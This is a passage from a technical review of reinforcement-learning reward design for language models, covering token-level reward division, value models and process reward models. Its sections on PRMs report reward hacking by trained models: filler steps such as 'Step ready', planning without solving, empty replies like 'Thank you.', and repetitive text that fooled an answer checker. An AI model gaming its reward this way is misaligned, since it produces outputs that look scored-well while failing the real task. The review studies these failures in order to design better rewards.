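the amount by which the token changed the expected reward. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem, then writes a step that lowers the chance to 20%. The step's weight is −0.4, even in a response that goes on to succeed. With the undivided reward and a baseline of 0.6, the step gets 0.4 one time in five and −0.6 the other four times, which also averages −0.4.

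The gradient estimate is therefore already unbiased before the reward is divided. An accurate division reduces the estimate's variance, but an inaccurate one can add bias.

### When a wrong division adds bias

Some wrong divisions of the reward are harmless. Suppose a response has two parts, and only the second affects whether the answer is right. The training method weights each part by its own share of the reward plus the shares of all later parts.

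If each part gets half the reward, the second part has a weight of 0.5R, and its average gradient is half what it should be. If the first part gets the whole reward, the second has a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing about the choice made there, which is the one that mattered.

Now suppose the first share is a guess v, computed only from the prompt and the first part, and the second share is the remainder, R − v. The weights on the two parts are then R and R − v. The guess therefore acts as a baseline, as a potential does, and adds no bias however inaccurate it is.

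Shares lack this protection if they depend on the final reward or on later text. They also lack it, as potential-based shaping does, if the method credits each token with only its own share.

### Differences in a reward model's scores

RED divides the score of a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. The reward model reads a response from left to right, so it can produce a score after every token without further training. RED gives each token the change in that score:

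r̃ₜ = RM(x, y₁…yₜ) − RM(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, leaving a total of RM(x, y) − RM(x), where RM(x) is the score of the prompt alone. This is potential-based shaping in which the potential is the score of the partial response and the final potential is zero.

RED uses the partial response's score in place of the expected score of its completions. The two can differ widely, because reward models normally learn from complete responses. A list that stops after its first item may score badly even if every likely completion would score well.

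Li and colleagues compared RED with ordinary PPO on Nectar, a dataset of questions with ranked answers. They measured the average score the reward model gave and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's responses with its responses before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Score, PPO | Score, RED | GPT-4 wins and losses, PPO | GPT-4 wins and losses, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 33.5% and 31.5% | 59.5% and 20.5% |
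| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 38.0% and 25.5% | 44.5% and 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 28.5% and 22.0% | 33.5% and 28.5% |

RED raised the reward model's score for all three models, but only LLaMA-7B clearly improved in GPT-4's evaluation. For the other two, losses rose about as much as wins. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, the win rate in GPT-4's evaluation rose from 56.5% to 65.5% for LLaMA-7B and from 61.5% to 67.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and barely changed for LLaMA3-8B.

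Li and colleagues also tested an older method that divides the reward in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much the network uses each token. With LLaMA-7B on Nectar, this method scored −0.43, well below ordinary PPO. The weights depend on the complete response, so an error in them can bias the gradient.

To show that the division need not be accurate, Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward and subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward, which left the response's total reward unchanged. RED still beat ordinary PPO. But random noise doesn't depend on which token the model chooses, so it adds only variance. The test does not cover systematic errors, such as always crediting confident phrases.

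Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, found a case where using score differences as rewards worked worse than using a single score for the whole response. They trained a Llama-3.2-3B model with several kinds of reward and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the results. The model trained with their own method, a reward model trained to score sentences, won 58.5% of comparisons against the model trained on an ordinary response-level score. It won 76.5% against the model trained on sentence-to-sentence differences in that score and 79.1% against the model before reinforcement learning, so dividing the ordinary score removed most of the benefit of training.

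Qiu and colleagues attribute the harm to the reward model's errors on incomplete responses. In theory the differences act only as a baseline, so the harm probably came from added noise. A second result supports dividing the reward with a suitable model. With the same sentence-level reward model, training on separate sentence scores beat training on their sum in 55.8% of comparisons.

### Attributing a judge's decision to tokens

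*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where a judge model checks a response against a list of criteria. The judge outputs "True" or "False" for each criterion, and the response earns a fixed reward for each one it meets. The judge is a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of training.

Grad2Reward estimates how much each token contributed to the verdict. Inside the judge, each token is a vector of numbers called an embedding, eₜ. Let F be the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to its verdict, and let gₜ be the gradient of F with respect to eₜ. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

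F(e₁, …, e_T) − F(0, …, 0) ≈ Σₜ gₜ · eₜ,

so the software takes bₜ = gₜ · eₜ as the token's contribution. It then turns the contributions into positive shares that add up to 1, and multiplies them by the reward r for the criterion:

rₜ = r exp(bₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(bₖ/τ).

The temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. One backward pass through the judge gives the gradients for all tokens.

The expansion omits all higher-order terms, including every interaction between tokens. These terms can be large, because replacing every embedding with zero is not a small change. For example, if F were the product of two inputs, both equal to 1, each contribution would be 1 and they would sum to 2, but F would actually change by only 1. When the judge is almost certain, F is nearly flat, so all contributions are close to zero and the shares are almost equal.

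Converting the contributions to shares adds another error. With τ = 1, contributions of 1, 0 and −1 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, so a token that counted against the verdict still receives part of the reward. If the response fails the criterion, every token receives zero reward, which gives no information about which tokens caused the failure.

Each token's weight is the sum of its own share and all later shares, compared with the average over all tokens in the group. The shares depend on the complete response and the verdict, so they can bias the gradient. If the reward were split equally across a 100-token response, the last token would receive only 1% of it, even if that token contained the answer.

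Despite these errors, Grad2Reward scored higher than GRPO with undivided rewards on all four benchmarks. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as graded by the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also includes a variant that bases the shares only on the size of the gradient, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

| Training signal | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
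|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| GRPO, undivided reward | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| Shares from gradient size | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

Grad2Reward scored 2.2 to 5.4 points higher than GRPO with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the two medical benchmarks, the small Qwen model trained with Grad2Reward matched GRPO's performance in a little over half as many training steps.

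Dividing a reward poorly can be worse than not dividing it. The variant that based shares on gradient size did worse than GRPO on HealthBench and RaR-Science. The paper's comparison doesn't show this because its GRPO row repeats the starting model's scores.

### Token rewards from a privileged copy of the model

A copy of the model can also score tokens directly if it has information that the model being trained lacks. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ADRS, a method that does this for agents that complete tasks over many turns. The model first attempts a task without help. A frozen copy of the model then computes the probability of each token in the attempt, with written instructions for that kind of task added to the prompt.

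Within each turn, the software subtracts the average log-probability from that of each token, so the token rewards add up to zero. It gives them more weight if, among attempts at the same task, the ones that the instructed copy found more probable also tended to earn higher rewards. Since the zero sum leaves an attempt's total unchanged, GRPO would ignore these rewards. ADRS therefore adds them after GRPO has computed the advantage A of the whole attempt:

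Aₜ = A + ηZₜ,

where Zₜ is the standardised token reward and η sets its strength.

The added term depends on the token that the model chose, so it is not a baseline. It pushes the model towards tokens to which the instructed copy assigns high probability, whether or not they led to success. Zhang, Lin and colleagues show that the update matches that of a separate imitation objective when the policy is close to the rollout policy. They also note that a zero sum does not by itself guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

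This bias helped when the instructions were useful. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct succeeded 94.5% of the time after 150 training steps with ADRS, compared with 75.0% after GRPO. SDAR, an earlier method that also uses instructions during training, reached 84.4%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ADRS was again best on ALFWorld, at 96.1%, but SDAR did slightly better on question answering with a search engine (49.0% against 48.2%) and on a shopping task (82.8% against 79.7%). GRPO did not have the instructions, so the comparison with it also reflects their value.

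### Estimating the chance of success from continuations

With a pass-or-fail reward, V(s) is the probability that the model will solve the problem from a given point. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates this probability directly by sampling several continuations of the partial response from the model and taking the share that succeed. A step's advantage is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it.

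These estimates are unbiased but noisy. With nine continuations and a true success rate of one half, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 9) ≈ 0.17.

The error in a single estimate is larger than the value of most steps, since most steps change the chance of success little or not at all. The difference between two independent estimates has an even larger error, about 0.24. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take 200 continuations at each point.

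The method can still work, because the errors average out over many responses and the undivided reward is noisier. At a success rate of one half, a single pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, about twice the error in the difference between the estimates before and after a step. Errors in neighbouring steps also partly cancel, because if the estimate between two steps is too high, the first step gets too much credit and the second gets too little by the same amount.

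Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with VinePPO and with ordinary PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. VinePPO did better in as little as a third of the time, despite its extra sampling. It also reached higher test accuracy for a given training accuracy.

The main extra computation is generating the continuations. A response with eight measured points and nine continuations at each needs 72 extra partial responses. He and colleagues propose TRePO, which reduces this number by sampling at only some positions and interpolating between them.

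### Estimates from forced answers

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by making the continuations very short. It splits a response into 8 or 16 segments at points where the model was uncertain about the next token. At each boundary, the model must stop reasoning and immediately give eight separate answers of at most 16 tokens each. The share of correct answers is the potential Φ. Training with eight segments took 1.17 times as much computation as training with one.

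Φ measures the chance of success if the model stops reasoning, so it leaves out what further reasoning would add. A step that sets up the right equation may leave Φ at zero because the model cannot solve the equation in 16 tokens. With eight samples, the estimate of Φ has a standard error of about 0.18 when the success rate is one half.

The advantage of segment k, which runs from boundary sₖ to sₖ₊₁, is

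Aₖ = R + 0.3(γₖΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)),

where γₖ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. Suppose for a moment that γₖ = 1 and Φ is the true chance of success. Then R and the difference in Φ have the same average gradient, and the formula gives 1.3 times the correct one. In practice Φ is only a substitute, so the second part is biased, but R limits the effect. SHAPE also gives more of a segment's advantage to tokens where the model was uncertain.

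The discount γₖ favours shorter responses, which changes the best policy by design. Ai and colleagues prove that a correct response still always has a higher total reward than an incorrect one.

If the discount is too strong, however, it penalises progress. When Φ rises from 5/8 to 7/8, the difference term is 0.16 with γₖ = 0.9 but −0.01 with γₖ = 0.7. Ai and colleagues report that performance collapsed and the model cut its reasoning short when they lowered the minimum γₖ to 0.7. Their claim that this was mathematically inevitable is too strong, because R outweighs the penalty when the response is correct. Even if Φ rose from 7/8 to 1, a segment of a correct response would keep an advantage of about 0.95.

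The table gives average accuracy and response length on five mathematics benchmarks. MRT is an earlier method that uses R + α(R − Φ(sₖ)), where α is a fixed weight.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
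| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE was the most accurate and used the fewest tokens in all three cases. Because it combines several changes, these results do not show how much of the improvement came from dividing the reward.

In MRT's formula, Φ(sₖ) is a baseline because it depends only on text written before segment k, so it cannot on average reward a model for deliberately entering bad states. Ai and colleagues argue that MRT does encourage this, because a recovery from a low Φ earns a larger bonus. They observed sudden increases in falling potentials late in MRT training, but these may have another cause.

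*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies forced answers to models that run code to crop or transform an image. The model answers once before the tool call and once after it, and the call's value is the change in the checker's score. If both answers are wrong, TACO does not penalize the call for the failure, so that the model keeps trying tools on hard questions. This rule depends on the later result, so it changes the objective, by design. The 7B model averaged 68.1% on 12 image benchmarks, against 63.7% for PyVision-RL-7B, the best comparable system, although the two also differ in other parts of their training.

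### Value models and generalised advantage estimation

A value model, such as the critic in PPO, predicts V(s) for any partial response in a single forward pass, without sampling continuations. This takes little compute, but errors in the predictions can bias the gradient.

Generalised advantage estimation controls how far training relies on these predictions. As *Start Classifying* (2026) sets out, it begins with the change in predicted value at each token, plus any reward received there. Without discounting, this is

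δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

with a value of zero after the end of the response. The advantage is then a weighted sum of the current and later changes:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the advantage is only the change in predicted value at the current step. With λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel and leave R − V(sₜ), the actual reward minus a baseline. For example, if a correct response with three steps earns a reward of 1, the advantage at each step with λ = 1 is 1 − V(sₜ).

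| Step | Predicted value before the step | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose the 0.8 is a mistake and the true value is 0.5. Then step 1 did not change the expected reward, but with λ = 0 it gets 0.3 of credit every time the value model makes this mistake. With λ = 1, the 0.8 affects only step 2, where it serves as a baseline and adds no bias. The disadvantage of λ = 1 is that every step's advantage contains all the randomness of the final result.

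He and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.95 as typical values of λ. In a long response, these values leave the advantages of early tokens almost entirely dependent on the value model, because the final reward enters the advantage of a token k positions before the end with a weight of λᵏ. With λ = 0.95 and k = 100, this weight is 0.6%. This may be why RED helped PPO, since it places rewards close to the tokens that produced them.

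### The dispute over value models

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, leave value models out of their analysis because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to devise general and scalable ways of obtaining reliable ones. The experiments in *VinePPO* support this concern. On reasoning tasks, value models barely did better than chance at picking the best of several possible next steps.

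Those who use value models reply that the usual training is at fault and that better training can make the predictions useful. He et al. expect PPO to have an advantage over GRPO if the value model starts from a good initialisation, which matters most when rewards are pass-or-fail. Some recent systems therefore train the value model before updating the policy. *Start Classifying* trains the value model to choose among categories of value instead of fitting a single number.

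*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) gives the value model the partial response along with several other responses to the same problem and their rewards. The value model can then compare a step with attempts that succeeded or failed, and it can learn to do so entirely from stored data. In the paper's experiments, this method did better than training without a value model. The other responses are independent of the one being evaluated, so the value model's predictions remain a valid baseline when λ = 1.

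Yang and colleagues observe that the choice between methods with and without a value model still rests on rules of thumb. They call for systematic comparisons across task types and model sizes to show when a value model is worth the extra resources.

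## Adding up step scores from a process reward model

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution. It usually judges whether the steps so far are correct, whereas a value model predicts whether the whole response will succeed. Some developers have used the sum of a PRM's step scores as a training reward. They want correct answers, but the sum measures how many steps look right, so a model can increase it without solving the problem.

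### How developers train a PRM

Developers collect solutions, split them into steps and label each step as correct (y = 1) or incorrect (y = 0). The PRM reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, and outputs a score r between 0 and 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy

−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r),

which pushes the score towards 1 for steps labelled correct and towards 0 for the others.

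The labels can come from people, as in PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements on the steps of mathematics solutions. Human labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels automatically. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 16 solutions to each problem and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. A language model wrote eight continuations from the end of each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one reached the right answer.

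This test is lenient. If the model succeeds 30% of the time from some point, at least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. An empty step such as "Step done" hardly changes that chance, so it usually gets the same label as the useful step before it. A PRM that has learned these labels well will therefore give high scores to some steps that contribute nothing.

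### Choosing answers and training on scores

PRMs are good at choosing among finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick from 1,024 answers that another model had written to each problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the PRM picked a correct answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer and 42.4% for taking one at random. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes an earlier experiment that used solutions from GPT-4. A PRM chose correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model that scored only complete solutions.

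Training a model on a PRM's step scores is harder than using them to choose among finished answers, for two reasons. First, the finished answers come from a model that was not trained on the PRM's scores, so few of them exploit its mistakes. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model to produce whatever scores best, including text unlike anything in the PRM's training data. Second, developers commonly rank finished answers by their lowest step score, so extra steps cannot help an answer, but reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards.

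### The filler-step failure

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. The reward was the sum of the step scores, plus 5 for a correct final answer, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Each step could score at most 1.

The model did worse than with the correctness reward alone. Its solutions got longer and had more steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one example, a response to a problem asking for the tenth term of a sequence began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 although they contained no mathematics. Many filler steps followed, including "Step ready" and "Step nothing". The return was 146.42, whereas a correct solution in five steps could earn at most 10.

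Five good steps at 0.95 add up to 4.75, or 9.75 with the reward for a correct answer, but a hundred filler steps at 0.9 add up to 90. The PRM gave some of the nonsense low scores, such as 0.12 for "Step ready" and 0.13 for "Step nothing", but a hundred steps at 0.15 still add up to 15. Because no score is negative, every extra step adds to the total, and a more accurate PRM would only reduce how much each filler step adds.

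### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two changes that limit the total. Write rₖ for the score of step k, K for the number of steps, and R for the reward for the final answer, here 5 or 0. Clip replaces each score with

min(rₖ − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. A step above the threshold earns nothing and a step below it costs reward. The reward-to-go, which is the reward from step k onwards, is

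R + Σᵢ₌ₖ min(rᵢ − η, 0),

with the sum running to the last step. This can never exceed R. With η = 0.9, the five good steps and the hundred filler steps at 0.9 all earn zero, so only the answer counts. A hundred filler steps at 0.15 cost 75. The total has no lower limit, however, and a sound step that happens to score below η also costs reward, so Clip gives the model a reason to write fewer steps.

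Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two
- rₖ for the last step but one
- 0 for the last step.

All the step scores except r₁ cancel in the sum, so the total reward for the response is r₁ + R. A hundred filler steps scored 0.9 each therefore contribute 0.9 to the total, and five good steps scored 0.95 each contribute 0.95. The reward-to-go from step k is rₖ + R, except at the last step, where it is R.

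Delta resembles potential-based shaping but has the opposite sign, since shaping subtracts the old potential from the new one. The sign matters because, under Delta, the reward for one step depends on the score of the next, so a step can influence a reward that came before it. Policy-gradient software leaves out that earlier reward when it weights the step. It therefore weights each step by its own score plus the reward for the answer, and the update does not follow the gradient of the bounded total r₁ + R.

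This is useful because the exact gradient of r₁ + R would ignore the scores of all steps after the first. But the last step gets no score, so when the model could either finish or add a well-scored step, the update favours the extra step. Bounding the total does not remove this local incentive, although training with Delta stayed stable in the experiments.

The table gives accuracy on MATH. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

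| Training reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With summed step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| With normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| With normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

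Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, while normalising the scores only delayed it. Their benefit over the correctness reward alone was small. Across six Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using both changed greedy accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points and raised sampling accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Most of the improvement over the starting models came from the correctness reward.

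### PURE: the lowest score instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues blame the summation itself. Their method, PURE, brings training into line with the way developers choose among finished answers, by valuing a response at its lowest step score. If w is the worst step, the reward-to-go from step t is

min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w.

The worst step and all steps before it share the credit or blame for its score, and later steps get none. A hundred filler steps scored 0.9 each now get an overall score of 0.9, which is less than the 0.95 for five good steps scored 0.95 each.

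To avoid rewriting the training software, Cheng and colleagues keep the summation but transform the scores first:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

The fraction gives low scores most of the weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and all others shrink to zero, so the ordinary sum of later rewards approaches the minimum. They used T = 0.1, which worked better in their tests than 0.01 or 1.

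One of Cheng and colleagues' training examples shows the difference. The response has three planning steps followed by six solution steps. In this version of the PRM, incorrect steps receive negative scores. The last three columns show the reward-to-go. Cheng and colleagues give the values for T = 1, and those for T = 0.1 follow from the formula.

| Step | Score | Summation | PURE, T = 1 | PURE, T = 0.1 |
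|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

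Before any baseline is subtracted, summation makes the planning steps more likely and all the solution steps less likely, including step 4, which was correct. A model that receives many such updates learns to plan without ever solving the problem. PURE makes every step less likely, much as an ordinary correctness reward does when the answer is wrong.

The transformed total is a weighted average that lies between the minimum and the plain average. With T = 0.1, nine steps at 0.9 and one mistake at 0.5 give 0.56, close to the true minimum. With ninety-nine steps at 0.9 and the same mistake, the total is 0.76. Filler steps can still hide an error, but the gain is limited because the total cannot exceed the highest score.

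### Results of PURE

With summation, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, even when the reward included some answer checks. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The PURE runs remained stable for more than 200 steps.

Cheng and colleagues then compared three kinds of reward on about 8,000 problems. One used only answer checks, one used only step scores, and one used step scores on every problem and answer checks on a random tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

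| Model | Before training | Answer checks | Step scores (PURE) | PURE plus 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

(For step scores alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the paper gives an average of 49.3%, but its five benchmark results average 48.3%.)

Step scores alone did about as well as answer checks and took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark. The combination did best on all three models. Its best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on the AMC23 competition benchmark, where it scored 82.5% and the other two rewards scored 60.0% each. On the other four benchmarks, the three rewards were within a point of each other for this model. The gains on the other two models were spread more evenly across benchmarks.

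These figures come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so they leave out any later decline. Every run of PURE without answer checks eventually ended in reward hacking. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the hacking began at about step 270, when the number of correct answers fell sharply while the step scores kept rising.

### Three kinds of reward hacking

Cheng and colleagues found three ways in which their models exploited the PRM, and each had a different cause.

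- **Planning without solving.** Summation caused this, as in the example above. In one response, the model described seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never calculated its value.
- **Putting everything in one step.** This came from an unsuitable baseline, which subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every step. A response with more steps therefore lost more. The software recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped writing blank lines. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline for each token that does not depend on the number of steps.
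- **Not answering at all.** The model wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether anything follows, so a harmless opening can score well even if it is the whole response.

The last kind was the most common when training used only step scores, and scoring a response by its lowest step score does not prevent it. Adding a step can never raise the lowest score, so the safest response is a very short one with nothing to criticise. An answer check gives such a response zero, which explains why checking answers on a tenth of the problems helped so much.

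### A collapse within five steps

Answer checks can also cause training to collapse. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with answer checks and doubled step scores, training was stable for 360 steps. Wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, but this did no harm because they earned no reward for the answer. At step 361, the checker began to accept some long, highly repetitive responses as correct. By step 365, reward and accuracy had collapsed. Each step made one parameter update, so the collapse took at most five updates.

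The checker evaluated only the final answer, and the PRM's training data contained no examples of endless repetition, so neither could distinguish these responses from good ones. Cheng and colleagues tried giving zero reward to correct responses that a repetition detector flagged. This did not help much, because the detector looked for identical strings and the model learned to repeat itself in slightly different words.

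### Averaging the scores

A simpler way to limit the sum is to divide it by the number of steps. *PRPO* (2026) describes adding this average to the outcome reward as common practice. With averaging, five good steps at 0.95 earn 0.95 and a hundred filler steps at 0.9 earn 0.9, so the filler no longer earns more.

Averaging step scores lets high-scoring steps make up for a bad one. If four steps score 0.95 and a fatal mistake scores 0.1, the average is 0.78, and adding 95 filler steps that score 0.9 raises it to 0.89. Gao and colleagues found this weakness when they tested averaging on artificially altered solutions. When they repeated the last sentence enough times, the altered solution scored higher than the original.

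Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, also average the scores over each response, but in the loss that trains the PRM, to reduce reward hacking. Their PRM needs no step labels because it learns to score solutions by a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, above failed attempts by the model in training. Updates alternate between the PRM and the model in training, so the PRM keeps learning from the model's latest failures and can correct some of its own mistakes that the model has begun to exploit. Wu and colleagues also give the PRM's reward only 5% or 10% of the weight of the outcome reward.

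| Training reward | Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B, coding | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 31.7% | 24.1% | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| With a fixed PRM (Math-Shepherd) | 30.7% | 25.7% | 36.1% | 36.4% |
| With rePIRL | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 39.8% |

The fixed PRM lowered accuracy in mathematics and raised it slightly in coding, while rePIRL improved on the outcome reward in all four cases. Part of rePIRL's advantage may come from the stronger model's solutions, which the outcome-only runs did not use. But imitating those solutions before reinforcement learning gave worse results than outcome-only training in three cases and about the same in the fourth, so access to them does not by itself explain the gain. The contribution of averaging is unknown because Wu and colleagues did not test summation under the same conditions.

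### DeepSeek-R1's verdict

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes trying PRMs and abandoning them for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the process. The paper says PRMs are useful for ranking answers and guiding a search, but found their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the overhead. It adds that this failure does not show that PRMs cannot work.

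Results from 2026 support the warning about reward hacking. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained on PRM scores reached rewards above 0.9 while their accuracy stayed near zero. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge can cause a similar collapse even without summation. In that study, a language model compared each complete solution with a reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Trained on this score alone, Qwen2.5-7B reached 44.0% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, in the first 300 steps. Its responses then grew much longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward rose to its maximum.

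The same experiments show a way to use such scores safely. Tan and colleagues first multiplied the judge's score by the correctness reward, so that wrong answers received no reward. This prevented the collapse, but the best accuracy was 46.7%, barely above the 46.3% reached with the correctness reward alone. They then calculated two advantages and added them. The first compares all responses in the group by correctness, and the second compares only the correct ones by the judge's score. This reached 51.3% and improved average accuracy for all five models they tested.

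The second advantage matters most late in training. With the correctness reward alone, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, as more groups became all correct or all wrong. Comparing the quality of correct responses gives the model something to learn from when every response in a group is correct.

This also changes the objective. Suppose three of four responses are correct and score 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The first advantage is 0.58 for each correct response, and the second is 1.41 for the best one and −0.71 for the other two. Those two therefore total −0.13, so the update makes them slightly less likely even though they are correct. The wrong response still gets by far the lowest total, −1.73.

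Other methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues also use the answer check to limit the PRM's influence. Posterior-GRPO, for code generation, adds the process reward only if the code is correct. PROF uses the PRM to select training examples, keeping correct solutions with high step scores and wrong ones with low scores. VPPO uses the PRM to find the first mistake in a failed solution, then rewards the steps before the mistake and penalises those after it.

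The objection about compute also has support. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded each segment of a solution according to sampled continuations, as VinePPO does. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this method scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. It finished 14.3 points behind GRPO with equal tokens and 7.8 points behind with equal training time. A PRM takes less compute because it scores a step without generating continuations. But none of the four finer-grained rewards that Singh and colleagues tested, including some that took less compute, beat GRPO with equal training time. Training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics took 13.3 hours with rePIRL and 9 hours with the outcome reward alone, and Wu and colleagues did not compare the two with equal training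 time.

DeepSeek-R1's conclusion has therefore held up when PRM scores are the main reward, at least when the PRM stays fixed. It seems too strong when the scores supplement a reliable answer check. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether the remaining problems are fundamental or come from poor implementation.

Step scores may be more useful for agents that work through many turns, because the final result gives little information about which turns helped. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) has a PRM judge each turn several times, using what happened next as evidence, and adds the average of these judgements to the outcome reward. It compares actions only with others at the same position in the task, and it reports that the step scores help in long tasks. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a difficult programming task that the model failed before training and after 40 and 80 training steps, so the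 outcome reward was the same each time. Over those three attempts, the share of successful stages rose from two of eight to four of seven and then five of six, and after 120 steps the model solved the task. This is only one task, chosen as an illustration, but it shows progress that the outcome reward could not measure.

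## The reward used in training from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores from a reward model, which models human preferences and scores only complete responses. Most developers combine this score with a per-token penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. Lambert calls this penalty the most popular way to restrain RLHF as of 2026.

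Developers add the penalty to limit reward hacking, which in the worst case leaves the policy writing nonsense that happens to score well. The objective is therefore

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

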